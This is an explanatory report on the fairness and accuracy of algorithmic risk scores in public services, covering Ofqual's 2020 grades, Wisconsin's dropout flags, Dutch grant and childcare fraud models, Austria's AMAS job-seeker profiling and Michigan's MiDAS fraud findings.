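Past results are a poor guide when a school enters only a few students for a subject, so Ofqual exempted small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the entry in past years, an average that leans toward the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, they got a mixture of the teachers' grades and the calculated ones, and above 15 they got only the calculated grades. If the girl had been one of four students at a school that had entered six over the previous three years, the mean would have been 4.8 and she would have got her A*.

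Because teachers' grades were generous, the exemption raised results more in subjects where small classes were common. About 70% of the schools teaching music or German had small classes, and the share of students getting an A or better rose by 16.5 percentage points in music and 13.3 in German. In psychology, where 8% of schools had small classes, it rose by 0.5 points. Ofqual had foreseen this and could have offset the extra high grades by lowering everyone else's, but decided that this would be unfair to students in larger classes.

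The gains also differed by type of school:

| | A or A* in 2019 | A or A* in 2020, as calculated | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive schools | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

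Private schools gained most in percentage points, but they also started with the highest share of top grades. That share grew by about 11%, compared with 10% at comprehensives and only about 1.5% at the colleges. The colleges probably gained less because they tend to teach large groups, which would have had few exemptions. Ofqual attributed the differences to normal yearly variation, but the changes had ranged over less than three percentage points the year before, compared with more than four in 2020.

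### What Ofqual's equality analysis could detect

The calculation lowered 39% of the 718,276 A-level grades that teachers had proposed, or about 281,000, and raised about 2%. It lowered 35.6% of all the proposed grades by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more.

Before using the method, Ofqual tested it for bias by applying it to 2019, when real results existed, and looking for a link between the errors and the kinds of students at each school. The links were very small. Afterward, it compared the gaps between groups in 2020 with those in 2018 and 2019, among students with similar GCSE results and backgrounds. Only one change was large enough to count by Ofqual's standard. Boys had led girls by about a tenth of a grade, and that lead disappeared. The gap between Black and white students grew from 0.09 to 0.14 of a grade, too small a change to count. The gap between students from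 the richest and poorest areas shrank from 0.10 to 0.04. Ofqual concluded that there was no evidence of bias in the process.

Both checks compared groups' results with their past results, so a method that reproduces each school's past results should pass almost automatically. Ofqual said that it did not intend the process to narrow existing gaps. The checks could not detect cases like the girl in the biology class, because underestimates at one school can cancel out overestimates at another. For the test on 2019 data, Ofqual also had to assume that teachers' rankings were correct.

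Under the calculated grades, students from better-off areas lost more of the As and A*s their teachers had predicted, and students from poorer areas lost more of the lower grades, according to Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020). Schools Week's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports the regulator's explanation that better-off students usually get higher grades, which leaves less room for generous predictions.

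Students received the calculated grades on August 13. Four days later, after a public outcry, Ofqual told the exam boards to give each student the higher of the calculated grade and the teacher's grade, according to Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020*. At least 37.7% of A-level entries must therefore have received an A or A*. The reversal removed the limit on strong students at weak schools, but it brought back the advantage of having a generous teacher. Ofqual later concluded that nobody can know which of the two grades was more accurate.

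### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's education department ran its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system was meant to bring students help by estimating each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It used more than 40 facts, including test scores, absences, disciplinary record, family income, sex and race. Some described the school, such as its size and the share of students who were not white. Twice a year, schools got a list with each student's name marked green, yellow or red, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023).

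The department, quoted by PBS Wisconsin, defended the system as using the past to predict the future in order "to change course in the present". The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, used Wisconsin as an example in a report arguing that civil rights laws were failing to protect students from racial discrimination, according to *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* (García Mathewson, 2023).

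Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the students marked green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those marked yellow and just under 70% of those marked red. The system ranked pairs of students correctly by risk about 80% of the time, while COMPAS ranked pairs of defendants correctly about 70% of the time. But by a rough calculation from these figures, only about half of the students who did not graduate on time had been marked red.

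In 2023 The Markup reported that the false alarm rate of Wisconsin's early warning system for dropouts was 42 percentage points higher for Black students and 18 points higher for Hispanic students than for white students, according to Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts*.

Perdomo and colleagues found what looks like the opposite problem. The system underestimated students' chances of graduating, especially for white students. Among students whose actual chance was 80%, white students had scores of about 35% and other students about 60%. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached white students before other students at the same risk. Students with disabilities and students from low-income families were at a similar disadvantage.

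The two findings can both be true if false alarms are counted as a share of students who graduated, because graduation rates differed so much between white and Black students. In 2019–20, 94% of Wisconsin's white students and 75% of its Black students graduated on time. For a school deciding which students to tutor, the order of the list matters more than the false alarms.

### Whether the flags helped

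Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of a red label by comparing students just on either side of the boundary between yellow and red. Their scores were almost identical, so a difference in graduation should come from the label and whatever followed from it. A red label raised the chance of on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6. The result is therefore consistent with both no effect and a substantial one, although the study is often read as showing that the system did not work. The estimate also covers only students near the boundary, not those at the highest risk.

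A weak effect would not be surprising. Schools had no firm instructions on what to do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help students got, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out. Without that record, a researcher cannot tell a useless score from a useful one that nobody acted on.

Randomized trials elsewhere have had modest results. In one, the US Department of Education assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early-warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer chronically absent students, but no fewer suspensions or students with low average grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that fewer students also failed courses. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

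Perdomo and colleagues also showed that choosing Wisconsin students by the characteristics of their school and district would raise graduation about as much as choosing them by individual scores. Poverty divides the state's school districts so sharply that, within a single school, race, sex and test scores are only weakly related to who graduates. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts.

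The argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. A program then only has to avoid students who would probably graduate without help, and a school's record is enough for that. If tutoring helps a particular kind of student most, information about individual students is more useful. Choosing by school would also miss struggling students at successful schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming that the result holds in places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

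Ofqual and Perdomo et al. both relied on the fact that a school's past results predict its future ones. That is a good reason to send a school more tutors but a much worse reason to give a particular student a lower grade, because a grade is supposed to describe what that student can do.

### When a flag meant to help does harm

A dropout flag can harm a student when people see the label but the student gets no help, or when someone uses the score to turn the student away.

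Teachers who see a red mark may expect less of a student. The Markup raised this possibility for students of color in Wisconsin, and *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction stigmatizes students no matter how accurate it is. One student in The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) was "thrown for a loop" to learn that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures. The student wanted the state to use the information to improve schools like those on the north side of Milwaukee. Perdomo and colleagues recommend something similar.

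This is testimony and argument, not a measurement of harm. The comparison at the yellow-red boundary is a partial test, because it captures both any damage from the label and any benefit from help. The best estimate is that red labels did more good than harm, but the comparison cannot rule out a small net harm. It also would not detect humiliation that did not affect whether a student graduated.

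The use of the score matters even more in higher education. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, trained models to predict which American students would complete a college degree, using a national survey that had followed students since 2002. The models made different mistakes for different groups:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who succeeded, wrongly predicted to fail | 19% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
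| Students who failed, wrongly predicted to succeed | 33% | 28% | 65% | 73% |

If a college used these predictions to decide whom to admit, the mistakes would harm Black and Hispanic students most. If it used them to offer advice and tutoring, it would usually miss the white and Asian students who were going to fail. Gándara and colleagues tried several standard corrections, some to the data before training and others to the model itself. The corrections reduced some gaps, but none removed the disparities across all the groups.

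Predictions made during a course can rely more on what a student is doing and less on what similar students did in the past. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) cites a model that used early assignments and online activity to predict final grades with about 94% accuracy by the sixth week. Other models have used e-book logs and Wi-Fi connections to predict who will fail, so relying less on group history can mean monitoring each student more closely.

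### Dutch student grants

Dutch students who live away from their parents get about €200 more a month in student grants. DUO, the agency that pays the grants, looked for students who claimed the higher rate while living at home. Between 2012 and 2023 it gave more than 350,000 students a risk score, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025).

The score used three facts about each student. It was higher for students who were younger, took a vocational course or lived closer to their parents, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024). Investigators then decided which students to check, often with a home visit.

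None of the three facts is about ethnicity, but distance was a proxy for it. Students with a migration background tend to live nearer to their parents, according to government statistics cited in Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with 'non-Dutch' names targeted*. Distance is a plausible clue, since a student registered two streets from the family home could easily still be sleeping there, but the student could also really have moved. DUO never evaluated whether its score worked. A proper evaluation would have compared how much abuse inspectors found among high scorers and among students chosen at random.

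Inequality also came from sources other than the score. Even among students with low scores, inspectors visited those of non-European descent more often than others, according to Statistics Netherlands figures in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that investigators also found it suspicious when students lived with a brother or an aunt, although the law entitles those students to the higher grant.

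Journalists uncovered the pattern in 2023. They asked 70 lawyers about students they had defended against DUO. The 32 who supplied information reported 376 court cases, and the student had a migration background in 367 of them. These figures, from Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases*, cover only students who went to court with a lawyer who answered the survey, so they cannot show how unequal the checks were overall. In response, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the use of the algorithm and commissioned the accounting firm PwC to investigate.

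PwC concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities. The government apologized in March 2024, a few years after a scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits. It first announced €61 million in compensation. By April 2026 it had set aside €80 million, with payments of up to €2,000 per student on top of the repayment of fines and reclaimed grants, according to Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*.

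## Employment: scoring job seekers and benefit claimants

In most European countries, people who register as unemployed meet a caseworker, who can offer a training course, subsidize their wages at a new job or give them a list of vacancies. Courses and subsidies are expensive, and many people find work without them, so public employment services try to work out early who needs help. Some leave this to the caseworker's judgment, and others use a fixed rule, such as offering a course after a certain time out of work. A growing number use the records of earlier job seekers to calculate a score for each person, a practice the services call profiling.

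A poor score can get a job seeker more support or less, depending on the service. Most services that use profiling give more support to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Austria planned to spend most on people with middling prospects, so a job seeker there could get less support by scoring too high or too low.

### Austria's three groups

The Austrian service, known as the AMS, announced its profiling system, AMAS, in October 2018. It began testing the system that November and planned to make it compulsory for caseworkers from January 2021. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, pieced together how it worked from official documents. The system sorted people by two predictions:

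| Group | Predicted chance of work | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| A (high) | At least 66% for 90 days of work in the next 7 months | Little, since these people should find work alone |
| B (middle) | Everyone else | Most of the money for courses and subsidies |
| C (low) | 25% or less for 180 days of work in the next 24 months | Less, with an outside organization taking over supervision |

The AMS said that, in its experience, expensive programs did little to improve the hiring chances of people in groups A and C. If so, moving the money to group B would get more people into work. But AMAS estimated people's chances of being in work, not how much a program would improve those chances, and it used the records of people whom caseworkers had already helped to different degrees. Two people could both have a score of 20% even if a course would do nothing for one and was the other's only way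 back into a job.

Accounts differ on how much support group C would have lost. Some describe its members as cut off from the agency's own programs. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on a later court case about EU data-protection law, they kept access to 90 to 95% of the support measures and lost only expensive specialized training. Losing that training could still be serious, because a long course is probably the measure most likely to change what work someone can do.

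### The weights for women and foreigners

AMAS consisted of 96 models, one for each combination of two outcomes, four kinds of job seeker and twelve points in a spell of unemployment. The models used a person's age, sex, citizenship, education, health, care duties, occupation, work history and local labor market. The agency said work history counted most, in answers to an official inquiry published by the digital-rights group epicenter.works.

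*Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), a paper from the company that built the system, gives the weights for one of the short-term models. Being a woman had a weight of −0.14. Compared with Austrian citizenship, citizenship of another EU country had a weight of +0.16 and citizenship of a non-EU country −0.05. Care duties took off a further 0.15, but only for women. All these weights are much smaller than the −0.67 for a health impairment.

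The model adds up a person's weights to a total *L* and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*L*)). An Austrian man who scores 67% goes into group A. A woman with the same record scores 64% because the model gives women a negative weight, which helps her at this boundary by putting her in group B, where support spending is concentrated.

The deduction that gives some women a course at the upper boundary would deny one to others at the lower boundary. If a long-term model also took off 0.14 for being a woman, a man with a 26% chance would stay in group B, while a woman with the same record would score 23% and drop into group C.

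The agency defended the weights as capturing the "harsh reality" of the labor market. Employers do treat women and foreigners worse, and a model that ignored this would overestimate their chances. An accurate model would therefore give people whom employers discriminate against more help near the 66% mark but less near the 25% mark. Allhutter and colleagues feared that withholding help would make the low predictions self-fulfilling. A person in group C who gets less training is less likely to find work, and the next version of the model would be trained on that result.

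The AMS said it counted care duties only for women because these duties had little effect on men's job prospects. That may be true of men on average, but a father raising children alone would have got no deduction.

### Young job seekers in Vienna

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) were the first to test AMAS against real people's outcomes, in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*. They used a survey of young people who had registered as unemployed in Vienna in 2014, linked to official employment records. They selected 678 people under 25, set aside 30% of them (about 200) for the test, and scored them with the weights that the AMS had published for young adults.

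The model put 67% of job seekers in the right group. Since only about a third of these job seekers found 90 days of work within seven months, putting everyone in group B would have been about as accurate. The model ranked a person who found work above one who did not 65% of the time, compared with about 70% for COMPAS. Only half of the people it placed in group A found work, whereas the agency's own documentation had reported 73%.

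Among people who did not find work, the model also wrongly placed a larger share of women than men in group A, a gap of 19 percentage points. The rate for both sexes together was 7%, which implies that the model made this mistake for roughly one in five of these women and almost none of the men. The direction of the gap is clear, but its size is uncertain because it is based on about ten people in the test group.

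The published weights lowered women's scores, but young adults had their own model, which gave being a woman a weight of +0.20 and care duties a weight of −1.05. Suppose a young man scores 63%, which puts him in group B. A woman with the same record and no children scores 68% and goes into group A, while a mother with that record scores 42%. AMAS could therefore underrate women in one model and overrate many of them in another. In the Viennese data, women were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work, but 19 points more likely to be placed in group A.

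### Which mistake costs the job seeker

A young woman whom the model wrongly places in group A does not get the help she needs. For the job seeker, this is much worse than being wrongly placed in group B. A man wrongly placed there gets a course he could have done without, which costs the agency money and takes a place someone else could have used.

About six in seven mistakes in the Viennese test were unnecessary offers of help. The misclassification rate of more than 30% is therefore a fair criticism of an agency that wanted to save money, but it greatly overstates how many people would have gone without support. For people who needed help, the important figure is the 7%, nearly all of them women.

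Even those women might not have lost any support. The AMS had said that people under 25 would keep full support whatever their group, and its rules barred it from sending them to outside supervisors as members of group C. Achterhold and colleagues therefore tested AMAS on the people its scores were least likely to hurt. Their study shows that the young-adult model was weak and uneven, but it cannot show how often the system would have wrongly rated the job prospects of a 45-year-old woman or a refugee as poor.

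Help also distorts the outcome count, as with tutoring and dropout scores, because caseworkers had already offered it to some of the young people. When Achterhold and colleagues reran the test on people who had not taken part in an AMS program in the previous four years, accuracy fell to 62%. That check accounts for earlier help but not for help given during the seven months.

### A ban, a reversal and no system

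Austria's data protection authority banned AMAS in August 2020, with effect from January 2021. Its main reason, according to a ruling by Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), was that no law specifically allowed the AMS to make such predictions about people. The authority also argued that AMAS broke Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which forbids most fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. Caseworkers had the final say, but only under internal guidelines, and the authority thought some might simply adopt the score.

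The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020, reasoning that Article 22 covers only decisions with no human involvement. Three years later, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that judgment. It relied on a new European Court of Justice ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Under that ruling, a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person who formally decides is largely guided by it. The lower court therefore had to determine how much AMAS would influence the result, even though caseworkers had the final say.

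On September 1, 2025, the lower court again annulled the ban. It held that caseworkers had full authority to decide and could override the system using other information, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). PPC Land reports that caseworkers had to interview each job seeker first and that the software could not overwrite their corrections. It also reports that managers could see whether a caseworker routinely accepted the scores, and that staff were trained to consider factors the model left out, such as motivation, debt and housing.

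These are sensible safeguards, but the court was judging a system that had never been compulsory. It relied mostly on rules and training to conclude that the score would not guide caseworkers. The judgment did not decide whether AMAS was fair to women or foreigners, since the case was about data protection.

The ban had also covered storing and processing the data, so the AMS deleted everything connected with AMAS in the fall of 2020, before it won in court. The deleted work was worth about €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. Johannes Kopf, who heads the service, complained that public criticism had prejudged the case, but said that AMAS would not return because too much time had passed and an agency starting now would probably use AI instead of the old regression models.

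### More accurate and less equal in Flanders

The Flemish employment service in Belgium uses a model that predicts long-term unemployment. A false positive here is a person whom the model rates as high risk but who finds work before becoming long-term unemployed. This is the opposite of the mistake that the term describes in Vienna. If a high-risk rating brings help, a false positive gets help without needing it.

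Sam Desiere and Ludo Struyven compared this model with a simple rule in a 2021 article in the *Journal of Social Policy*. The model was more accurate, but its false positive rates were more unequal. It was more likely to wrongly rate people as high risk if they were of foreign origin, older or disabled. At the most accurate threshold, job seekers of foreign origin who went on to find work were 2.6 times as likely as others to have been rated high risk. The gap depended strongly on the threshold.

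Part of the disparity in errors comes from unequal base rates, as with COMPAS, because people of foreign origin in Flanders are more often unemployed for a long time. A crude rule has more even errors partly because it barely distinguishes between people.

Whether the inequality harms anyone depends on what the service does with the rating. An extra phone call or an early offer of a course does little harm to a wrongly flagged person, but a caseworker who concludes that the person is hard to place could do a good deal. In Austria, the lowest scorers would have lost access to the most expensive training, so the same pattern of errors would have made foreigners who could find work more likely to be denied that training.

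### Which model to use in Germany

Christoph Kern, one of Achterhold's co-authors, led similar research on Germany. His team trained several kinds of model on the administrative records that employment offices there already keep. The government had not adopted any of these models, so the research shows only what profiling could do. According to Achterhold and colleagues, the models were about equally accurate but had very different consequences for fairness. They also tended to widen existing differences between women and men, and between foreigners and Germans.

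Ruben Bach, Kern and others then looked at the individuals behind those averages. They found that seemingly technical modeling choices changed which job seekers a model rated as high risk. An agency that picked a model because it was slightly more accurate could therefore be choosing, without noticing, to help one set of people over another.

Equal error rates would not settle the choice either. Sebastian Zezulka and Konstantin Genin showed that an allocation of support can satisfy common fairness measures and still fail to close the gender gap in unemployment. John Körtner and Bach worked on an approach in which an agency estimates how much each program would help each person and considers how unequal people's prospects were to begin with. This approach addresses the main weakness of AMAS by predicting the effect of help, but it needs much better evidence about which programs work for whom.

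### Shortlists in Barcelona

An employment service can also influence who gets a job by choosing whose résumé an employer sees. Barcelona Activa, the city council's development agency, sends employers shortlists of candidates. An analyst turns an employer's requirements into search terms, enters them into TalentClue, a commercial platform, and picks people from the results. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by age and sex, and neither the agency nor its auditors could see how it ranks them.

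*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) is an audit of this process. It covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

Overall, men and women seemed to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the picture changed when the audit compared shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job. The selection ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, so 1 means equal rates:

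| Jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact. European and Spanish law set no such threshold, and 0.8 is a poor dividing line here. One more shortlisting for every 800 or so entries for women would have brought the middle salary band up to 0.8, and the ratio of 0.829 for the best-paid jobs is hardly reassuring. The more informative result is that women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid jobs and worse in the others.

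Women's disadvantage was larger at some ages. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 13.3% of the men and 10.4% of the women. The overall gap between the sexes shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. But the shortlisting rate for everyone fell by about half over the same years, perhaps because more people were competing for each vacancy.

### What the Barcelona data cannot show

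The records do not include candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience, so the audit cannot show whether analysts passed over women as qualified as the men they chose. It also cannot separate the effects of the platform's ranking, the analysts' choices and the mix of people who registered. Nobody kept the search terms or a list of the candidates each search left out.

Galdón-Clavell argues that women's own preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs because analysts, not candidates, match people to vacancies. This rules out differences in how men and women apply, but analysts could still have acted on the preferred hours listed in candidates' profiles, and the audit has no data on that.

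The finding of overall parity is weaker than it looks. Barcelona Activa does not systematically ask employers what happened after they received a shortlist, so its record of who was hired is probably incomplete. A difference of 1.7 points would have been statistically significant with more than a few thousand recorded hires, which suggests that few of the 497,000 entries were recorded as hires. The salary ratios also seem to leave out many entries that had no salary attached, because men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.9%, higher than in any of the three salary bands.

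The records also give no sex for 24% of entries. People aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labor force, do not appear in the data. Either the service failed to reach them or somebody removed them, and the audit could not establish which. Candidates of Spanish origin had a shortlisting rate of 10.3%, against 5.8% for other EU candidates and 6.5% for those from outside the EU, but the last group had only 242 entries and the audit could not account for language skills.

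### Fraud findings in Michigan

Governments also use automated systems to look for fraud among unemployed people who claim benefits. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For almost two years the system issued findings of fraud itself, usually without a staff member looking at the case, whereas the Dutch score for student grants only selected people for inspection.

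A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a case claimants brought against the system's contractors and state officials. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. If the two did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that people had stopped checking once they were back at work. Someone who did not reply in time could have to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

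MiDAS created many of the mismatches itself by averaging earnings. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven. MiDAS could spread her pay evenly over all thirteen weeks, so she appeared to have earned $500 in each week she claimed.

The state later reviewed 22,427 of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made without staff and decided that about 93% of them did not involve fraud, so the positive predictive value was about 7%, compared with more than 50% for COMPAS in Broward County. Some of the claimants cleared of fraud may still have been overpaid by mistake. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

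The review cannot be used to calculate a false positive rate, because it did not cover the honest claimants whom MiDAS checked and did not accuse. The state also does not seem to have published the findings by race, sex or nationality, so it is unclear whether the system wrongly accused some groups more than others. It probably did, because averaging earnings would have harmed people with irregular work most, and an online questionnaire would have harmed people without reliable internet access. Michigan could probably check, because states ask claimants for their sex, race and age to report the totals to the US Department of Labor.

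## Leaving out, using or correcting for race, sex and nationality

Agencies often defend a score by pointing out that it does not use race, sex or nationality. The Public Safety Assessment, COMPAS and Allegheny County's screening tool all leave out race. Wisconsin's dropout scores included it, and Austria's AMAS gave weights to sex and citizenship. Leaving a characteristic out ensures that two people with the same answers get the same score, but the other answers may reveal the characteristic, and sometimes a score is less accurate without it.

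### Proxies

A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. Suppose a city wants a score to choose which benefit applications to investigate, and has records of 1,000 earlier applications, 800 from citizens and 200 from foreigners. Caseworkers found errors in 10% of the citizens' applications and 20% of the foreigners'. To make the score fair, the city deletes nationality from the records before building it. It keeps a record of whether each applicant moved house in the past year, which 20% of the citizens and 70% of the foreigners had done. Within each group, suppose people who had moved made errors no more often than people who had not.

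| | Citizens | Foreigners | Total | Applications with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in the past year | 160 | 140 | 300 | 44 (15%) |
| Did not move | 640 | 60 | 700 | 76 (11%) |

Moving seems to raise the risk of an error from 11% to 15%, but only because so many of the people who moved were foreigners. If the city investigates everyone who moved, it investigates 70% of the foreigners and 20% of the citizens without using nationality. The 160 citizens it investigates are no more likely than other citizens to have an error (10%). If caseworkers found more errors among foreigners because they read foreigners' forms more strictly, the score will reproduce that bias too.

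Deleting the question about moving would help only partly. Rent, family size and type of job could each carry some of the same information, and a model can combine them.

*Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026) measured how much information about race remains in police reports after an attempt to remove it. California requires prosecutors to make their first decision about charging someone from a police report with names, race and skin color blacked out. The three researchers built software that does this, and prosecutors used it in at least 119,030 cases in 2025. The researchers took 1,445 police reports that recorded the arrested person's race and had a language model rate the clues in each, such as neighborhoods, cars and clothing. They calculated how often a statistical model, given a white and a non-white person arrested in the same county, could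 correctly identify which was white.

A model that guessed race from the full reports was right 82% of the time. After the deletions that California requires, it was right 70% of the time, and deleting locations, hairstyles, and hair and eye color as well lowered this to 63%. A model given little more than the alleged offense was right 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The required deletions therefore removed only about 40% of what the reports revealed about race beyond those basic facts. An experienced prosecutor might guess better or worse than the model. Not every hint can be deleted, because a victim's exact words may hint at someone's race and also be evidence.

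### When leaving out sex makes a score wrong

Leaving sex out of a risk score can overstate women's risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical criminal records, and 40% of the men and 25% of the women will be arrested again. A score that ignores sex gives all 1,000 people the average risk, 37%. That is 3 points too low for the men and 12 points too high for the women, because most of the group are men. A court that flags anyone scoring above 35% would flag all 200 women, but it would flag none of them if the score included sex.

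In *Gender, Risk Assessment, and Sanctioning* (2016), Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which leaves out sex. Among 14,310 federal offenders, the tool predicted arrests well for both men and women, but at any given score it overestimated women's chance of arrest. In Broward County, too, high-scoring women were rearrested less often than high-scoring men. The federal prisons' PATTERN avoids this problem by using separate scales for men and women.

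One objection to using sex in a risk score is that a man gets a worse score than a woman with the same record because of what other men do. Eric Loomis made a version of this objection to the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016, arguing that the use of sex in his COMPAS scores violated his right to due process. He had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had referred to the scores. The court rejected his argument, reasoning that including sex made the tool more accurate and served no discriminatory purpose. It also found no proof that the judge had relied on sex.

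*State v. Loomis* supports sex-specific scores less strongly than it appears to. The parties disagreed about how COMPAS used sex, because the company kept its formula secret. Loomis also did not bring a claim under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, the usual basis for challenging government distinctions between men and women.

In other settings, courts have barred unequal treatment of men and women even when it was based on accurate generalizations. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled that Los Angeles's water department could not make women pay more than men into its pension fund, although women live longer on average. In 2011 the European Court of Justice stopped insurers from setting different prices for men and women. The women in Los Angeles had paid more because of an average for their sex, and a man given a higher risk score because he is male could make the same complaint.

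The case for using sex would also apply to race if accuracy were all that mattered. PATTERN overestimates the risk for Black men compared with white men, so a separate scale for Black men would lower their scores. But COMPAS slightly underestimated Black defendants' chance of arrest in Broward County, so a separate scale would have raised their scores there. Anyone who wants to use race only when it helps a disadvantaged group needs a reason other than accuracy.

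### Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefits model

The Dutch government helps about 583,000 households pay for childcare. Over six years, its tax authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of defrauding the scheme, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families went into debt, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

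From April 2013 to November 2019 the Dutch benefits office, Toeslagen, used a risk model to choose applications for checking. The finance ministry explained the model in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Staff chose a list of indicators and gave the model thousands of applications that they had already judged correct or incorrect. The model weighted each indicator by how well it distinguished correct applications from incorrect ones. Every month it scored new and changed applications from 0 to 1. Staff then checked the highest-scoring applications without knowing the scores or what had caused them.

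One indicator in Toeslagen's model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and a "no" raised the score. Toeslagen included it partly because a gang had registered Bulgarians at Dutch addresses and fraudulently collected benefits in their names. Staff had also found more mistakes in applications from foreigners, who sometimes struggled with the process. The model predicted which applications were incorrect, whether through fraud or honest mistakes. Under the office's harsh rules, a check could hold up a payment for months, and a parent could lose the money if they failed to send a document or the office mislaid it. Even a small mistake could mean repaying a large sum.

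The ministry looked at the 1,000 highest childcare scores and found that foreigners, single parents, city dwellers and families with incomes under €20,000 were overrepresented. These applicants also tended to have several children in childcare, for long hours and far from home. Poorer families receive larger benefits, which explains part of the pattern, but the state secretary conceded that the ministry could not rule out bias.

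The Dutch data protection authority examined the model's scorecards and training results and found that the model did not penalize dual nationality (*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2020). Writers often say that it did, as O'Sullivan (2026) does in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*. Because the model counted someone with both Dutch and Moroccan nationality simply as Dutch, the nationality indicator cannot explain why so many Dutch citizens from migrant families were among the victims. For them, the cause must lie in the model's other inputs or in what the staff did.

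The staff did use nationality in other ways. After a fraud tip in 2014, they requested data on all 6,047 applicants of one nationality. Between May 2018 and February 2019, the office ran 213 data searches connected with fraud tips, all of which included nationality. The model was also only one of the ways parents came under suspicion. The authority reports that staff received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month. At that rate the model would have selected about 8,000 over its lifetime, far fewer than the number of parents wrongly accused.

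Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argues that the model learned from its own selections and so flagged foreigners more and more. But according to the ministry, the nationality indicator lost weight as staff added more correct applications from foreigners to the training examples, including some from random checks, and Toeslagen dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018. The scorecards confirm that date. Nobody documented the model's training before March 2016, however, so such a feedback loop could have occurred in the early years.

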